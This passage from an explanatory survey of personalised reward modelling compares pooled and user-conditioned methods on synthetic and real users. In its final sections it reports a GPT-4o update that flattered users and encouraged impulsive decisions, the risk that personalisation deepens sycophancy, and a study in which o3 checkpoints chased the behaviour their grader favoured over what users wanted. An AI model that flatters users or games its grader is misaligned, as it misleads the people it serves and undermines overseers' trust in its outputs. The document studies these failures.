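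The method matches the preferences in the reward model, which can differ from the population's preferences. In an earlier example, 55% of users ranked three answers A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A. The pooled rewards were 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. A policy proportional to exp(r(y)) writes A 33% of the time and C 12% of the time, even though 55% of users like A best and none like C best.

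Varied output also doesn't ensure that each user gets the answer they prefer. A policy that matches the heat pump labels gives majority users the detailed answer 48% of the time and minority users the brief one 52% of the time.

### Robots that serve different users

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues tested whether a policy does better when it receives information about the user. They trained simulated robots for simulated users with different preferences. In a maze task, each user preferred positions closer to a goal of their favourite colour. In other tasks, robots moved a box to one of two places, put a bowl in one of five places in a home, or tidied kitchen objects by function or material.

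For the maze and box tasks, the reward model scored a fixed set of recorded movements, and a policy trained on those scores took the latent user vector as an extra input. The main alternative used one pooled reward and a policy with no information about the user.

In the maze, the pooled reward averaged over the two goals, so the pooled policy went to a wrong goal that neither kind of user wanted. In the box task, the policies without user information picked a location regardless of the user. In the kitchen task, they handled the objects on which users agreed and followed a single sorting rule for the rest. The user-conditioned maze policy reached the right goal about as often as a policy that was told the goal directly. Choosing the most informative comparisons for inferring a user's vector gave the same performance with half as many questions.

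These conditions were favourable because the users had clear and consistent goals. The bowl and kitchen tasks also required only one decision, with the robot choosing the place with the highest predicted reward, so they tested the reward model more than reinforcement learning.

The nearest equivalent for language models is Li and colleagues' experiment with simulated preferences about summary length. The policy learned which users liked short summaries, but it over-optimized a crude description of their taste and gave them empty ones.

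### Predicting synthetic users

Most later studies measure how accurately a reward model predicts a user's choices. Synthetic users make this easier because researchers can set how much those users disagree.

Poddar and colleagues built two users from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for several qualities of each response. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. They removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so a model without user information could hardly beat chance. With GPT-2 as the reward model, accuracy was 49.8% for the pooled version and 74.8% for Variational Preference Learning. When all the labels came from one user, the two methods were about equally accurate (77.0% and 77.2%).

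Nam and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from Variational Preference Learning than Poddar and colleagues did on the same kind of test, with 58.4% against 58.1% for a pooled reward. Poddar and colleagues had drawn each user's past choices from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, much like asking everyone questions from one survey. Nam and colleagues used two to four past examples, and the conversations changed between training and testing. These differences may explain the smaller benefit. If they do, the original gain depends on being able to ask new users questions the model saw in training.

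Their own method, PLUS, trains the text summariser and the reward model together. It reached 69.4% on the same test with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. Using GPT-4o as the summariser, without training it for the task, gave 59.3% even with a larger reward model, so a fluent summary wasn't enough. In a simpler test, models trained on users who preferred cats or dogs had to predict the choices of new users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 93.7% of the time and Variational Preference Learning 44.8%.

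Barreto and colleagues created more varied users. They computed 13 features of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each feature. After ten examples from a new user, their reward-feature model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

A reward model trained without user identifiers did no better than the unadapted model when only its last layer was refitted to each new user. The identifiers were useful during training because they helped the network learn which features people disagree about.

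Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention can fail to learn a new user's preferences from examples in a prompt. For some users, its predictions stay wrong however many comparisons the prompt contains. The paper proposes adding response times as a signal of how strong each preference is. The proof depends on the architecture, although the paper describes the obstacle as a basic limit of binary comparisons. The features are known in this setting, so ordinary logistic regression, which Barreto and colleagues use to adapt to new users, could recover a user's reward from the same comparisons.

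### Predicting real users

The gains are much smaller for real people. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on conversations from 1,000 participants in PRISM, an international dataset, and used it to predict the same people's choices in another conversation. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a pooled reward. For 308 people who were not in the training data, the pooled reward did better, at 62.9% compared with 59.7% for PLUS.

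Nam and colleagues suggest that the pooled model did well on new people by predicting the majority's choice, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of its users. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive. A model that received people's own ratings of what they value in an assistant did no better, at 62.6% for known users and 62.3% for new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports improvements for both known and new users on three datasets, including PRISM. Its method describes all users with a shared set of learned preference patterns, which helps when someone has supplied few choices.

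*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds PersonalRewardBench from the choices of real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The benchmark includes only people with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The paper's method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to guess why a user made each choice. It keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices and turns them into a description of the user, called a persona.

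A fine-tuned reward model with no user input beat all the earlier personalised methods it was tested against. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 68.3% on Chatbot Arena, while the best of three personalised methods scored 56.7%. On PRISM the figures were 64.3% and 58.2%. The model without user input had an advantage because it trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. Still, the result shows that more data on what people generally like can help more than a little data on each person.

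Adding personas to that reward model changed its accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in any of six settings, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. The following table collects results with and without user input:

| Users | Study | Without user input | With user input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two types | Poddar and colleagues | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Synthetic, two types | Nam and colleagues | 58.1% | 69.4% |
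| Synthetic, four types | Nam and colleagues | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| Real, known from training (PRISM) | Nam and colleagues | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Real, new (PRISM) | Nam and colleagues | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Real (PRISM, 8B model) | Ryan and colleagues | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Real (Chatbot Arena, 8B model) | Ryan and colleagues | 68.3% | 67.3% |

User information helped more when a general language model was the judge. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, examples of a person's past choices raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Demographic details didn't help that judge on PRISM, where its accuracy with them was 53.9%. On Chatbot Arena, each additional past choice added about 0.8 points, so people who use a system for months might benefit more than these datasets suggest.

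### From accurate rewards to better responses

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. The policy writes responses unlike those in the test set, and training pushes it toward the ones that the reward model overrates.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They scored up to 40 responses from two Gemma models with a pooled reward and with a reward adapted to each synthetic user from 30 examples. They then compared the two selections using the synthetic user's true score. The adapted reward's selection scored higher more often, and its advantage grew with n. The adapted reward was therefore better even on responses from models that had not supplied its training data, at least for users whose tastes fit its design.

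Another test used publicly available reward models in place of users. Each had been trained on many people's labels, so its preferences were a group average. After 50 examples, the adapted model predicted their choices at least as well as the pooled model in most cases. These preferences are closer to real taste than adverb counts are, but the test doesn't show how well the method works for one person.

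Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries that PLUS had written about new PRISM users. A reward model that received each user's own ratings of what they value scored the personalised responses above GPT-4o's default responses 72% of the time. That model had predicted new users' actual choices only 62.3% of the time, so the win rate is weaker evidence that the users would have liked the personalised responses than that the model scores them highly.

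The summaries also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting new users' choices from 65.9% to 72.1%. The stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from describing good answers in general, which a stronger model can already identify.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the link between reward accuracy and policy quality in *Personalized RewardBench* (not the similarly named benchmark by Ryan and colleagues). The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of generally good responses. In each pair, one response meets a particular user's needs and the other is designed to ignore them. They used six scalar reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model with PPO. A larger language model then judged the results against each user's known requirements.

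On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of policy behaviour, but they compared only six models, and with six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They defend the rankings by noting that each model's accuracy is based on about 1,000 comparisons per subject area. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

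They also found that adding a user's raw history to the prompt of a standard reward model lowered its accuracy. Training another model to turn the history into a list of likely requirements recovered the loss and often improved on the original accuracy. When the reward model received the true requirements, its accuracy was nearly perfect. On this benchmark, working out what the user wants is therefore harder than checking a response against a clear description.

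All of these experiments used simulated users, reward models or language models to judge the policies, rather than the users the policies were trained for, so the benefit to real people remains largely unmeasured.

### Allowing for disagreement without knowing the user

A developer who can't give the policy a user input can still train it to take disagreement into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result for pooled rewards, propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The model trains on ordinary labels without user identifiers. A wide distribution suggests hidden context, such as disagreement between users.

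The optimiser still needs one number, so the developer has to choose a summary of the distribution. A risk-averse summary could be a low percentile, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk aversion on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. It greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Such responses score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness.

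In an earlier example, response A was worth 0.8 more than a comparator to every user, while response B was worth 1 more on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across users. If the base policy writes A and B equally often and τ = 0.1, training on the mean gives B 88% of their combined probability. Subtracting half the standard deviation reduces B's score to 0, so the policy almost always writes A.

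The drawback of a risk-averse score is that the policy avoids responses some users would value highly. In the college admissions example, scores vary more across users for an answer that mentions the Pell Grant than for one that omits it, so a risk-averse score may penalise information that poorer students need.

Comparisons also don't fully determine which response is risky. In the heat pump example, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 2.3 across users. If the detailed answer is worth 0 to everyone, all the variation comes from the brief answer, and subtracting half the standard deviation favours the detailed one. If the brief answer is worth 0 to everyone instead, the same rule favours the brief one. How the model divides the variation between the two answers therefore depends on its assumptions and on comparisons with other responses.

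Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, preserve disagreement among annotators by training several reward functions. For each pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration, and prove that a small ensemble can come close to it without including extreme reward functions. The method needs no annotator identifiers, and each reward function can be used to train a separate policy.

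With one label per person, the heat pump labels split 51.7% to 48.3%, so an ensemble of ten would have five reward functions on each side, although the users split 70 to 30. The ensemble also doesn't capture which preferences go together. If half of users like brief answers about heat pumps and half like jokes in answers about tax, we can't tell from anonymous labels whether these are the same people.

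An ensemble also takes more resources to train and serve, and someone has to decide which policy answers each prompt. Choosing at random gives users a random mixture of answers, and if users pick the policy themselves, the system again needs input from the user.

A max-min objective trains a single policy to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first infers the groups by alternating between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's reward model. It then trains the policy on the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. The paper reports that average win rates rose by more than 16% over ordinary RLHF, and minority groups' win rates by more than 33%, without hurting the majority.

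To see what this does to the heat pump policy, suppose each user's less preferred answer gets a reward of zero. If the policy writes the brief answer with probability p, the majority's expected reward is p and the minority's is 4(1 − p). Without a KL penalty, the worse-off group's reward is highest at p = 0.8, where both groups get 0.8. The mean reward is then also 0.8, compared with 1.2 for always writing the detailed answer. If the developer first rescales both groups' rewards to the same range, the policy writes each answer half the time.

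The groups' sizes don't affect either result. The policy would be the same if the minority were 1% of users, so a tiny group, or one that the algorithm inferred from a few bad labels, can make the policy much worse for everyone else. The result depends on the arbitrary zero points and units of the rewards.

### When training serves the assumed user too well

All these methods try to represent what users would choose, but people sometimes choose responses that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

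In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

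Most users may share a liking for agreement, so better averaging wouldn't have fixed this. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two responses 55% of the time. The pooled reward gap is only 0.2, but if the base policy gives both responses equally often and τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering one 88% of the time. The reward could match people's choices accurately and still lead to a policy that many of them would reject on reflection.

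Knowing the user may make flattery more effective. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to people with harmful aims. They suggest that designers specify topics on which the model should not adapt. Ryan and colleagues expect personalisation to make sycophancy worse, since the model learns what each person most wants to hear. They recommend user descriptions that people can read and change, and separate checks against fixed ethical rules.

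Some personalised responses in the study by Nam and colleagues repeated the user's values back to them. One answer about cutting welfare benefits mentioned "the importance you place on safety and constructive advice". A judge given the user's stated values might reward such remarks even if they add nothing to the answer.

Personalisation can also narrow what people see. At τ = 0.1, the majority's heat pump policy almost never writes a detailed answer, so a user has little chance to discover a new taste for detail, and the developer collects almost no data that would reveal it. This matters little for answer length, but the same narrowing could happen with political opinions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that people made more one-sided searches with a conversational language model than with ordinary web search, and that a model that reinforced their existing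 views increased the bias.

The system's description of a user can broaden an answer if it covers how they like to learn about a subject, and narrow it if it covers what they already believe. When one PRISM user asked whether Jesus is the Son of God, GPT-4o's default answer gave the Christian view. PLUS had described this user as preferring balanced answers, and the personalised response added that Judaism and Islam do not share that view.

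Another risk is that the policy learns to satisfy whatever calculates the reward, even when users want something else. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader favored.

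The result comes from one run, and the researchers created the conflict. But a converted preference model is also a grader, and its judgments can differ from the assumed user's because of presentation order, the choice of comparator or a poor guess about an unfamiliar user. A policy that has learned to aim for high scores from the grader would follow those errors even if it could infer what the user wanted. Giving the policy a better description of the user wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the description doesn't change what training rewards.
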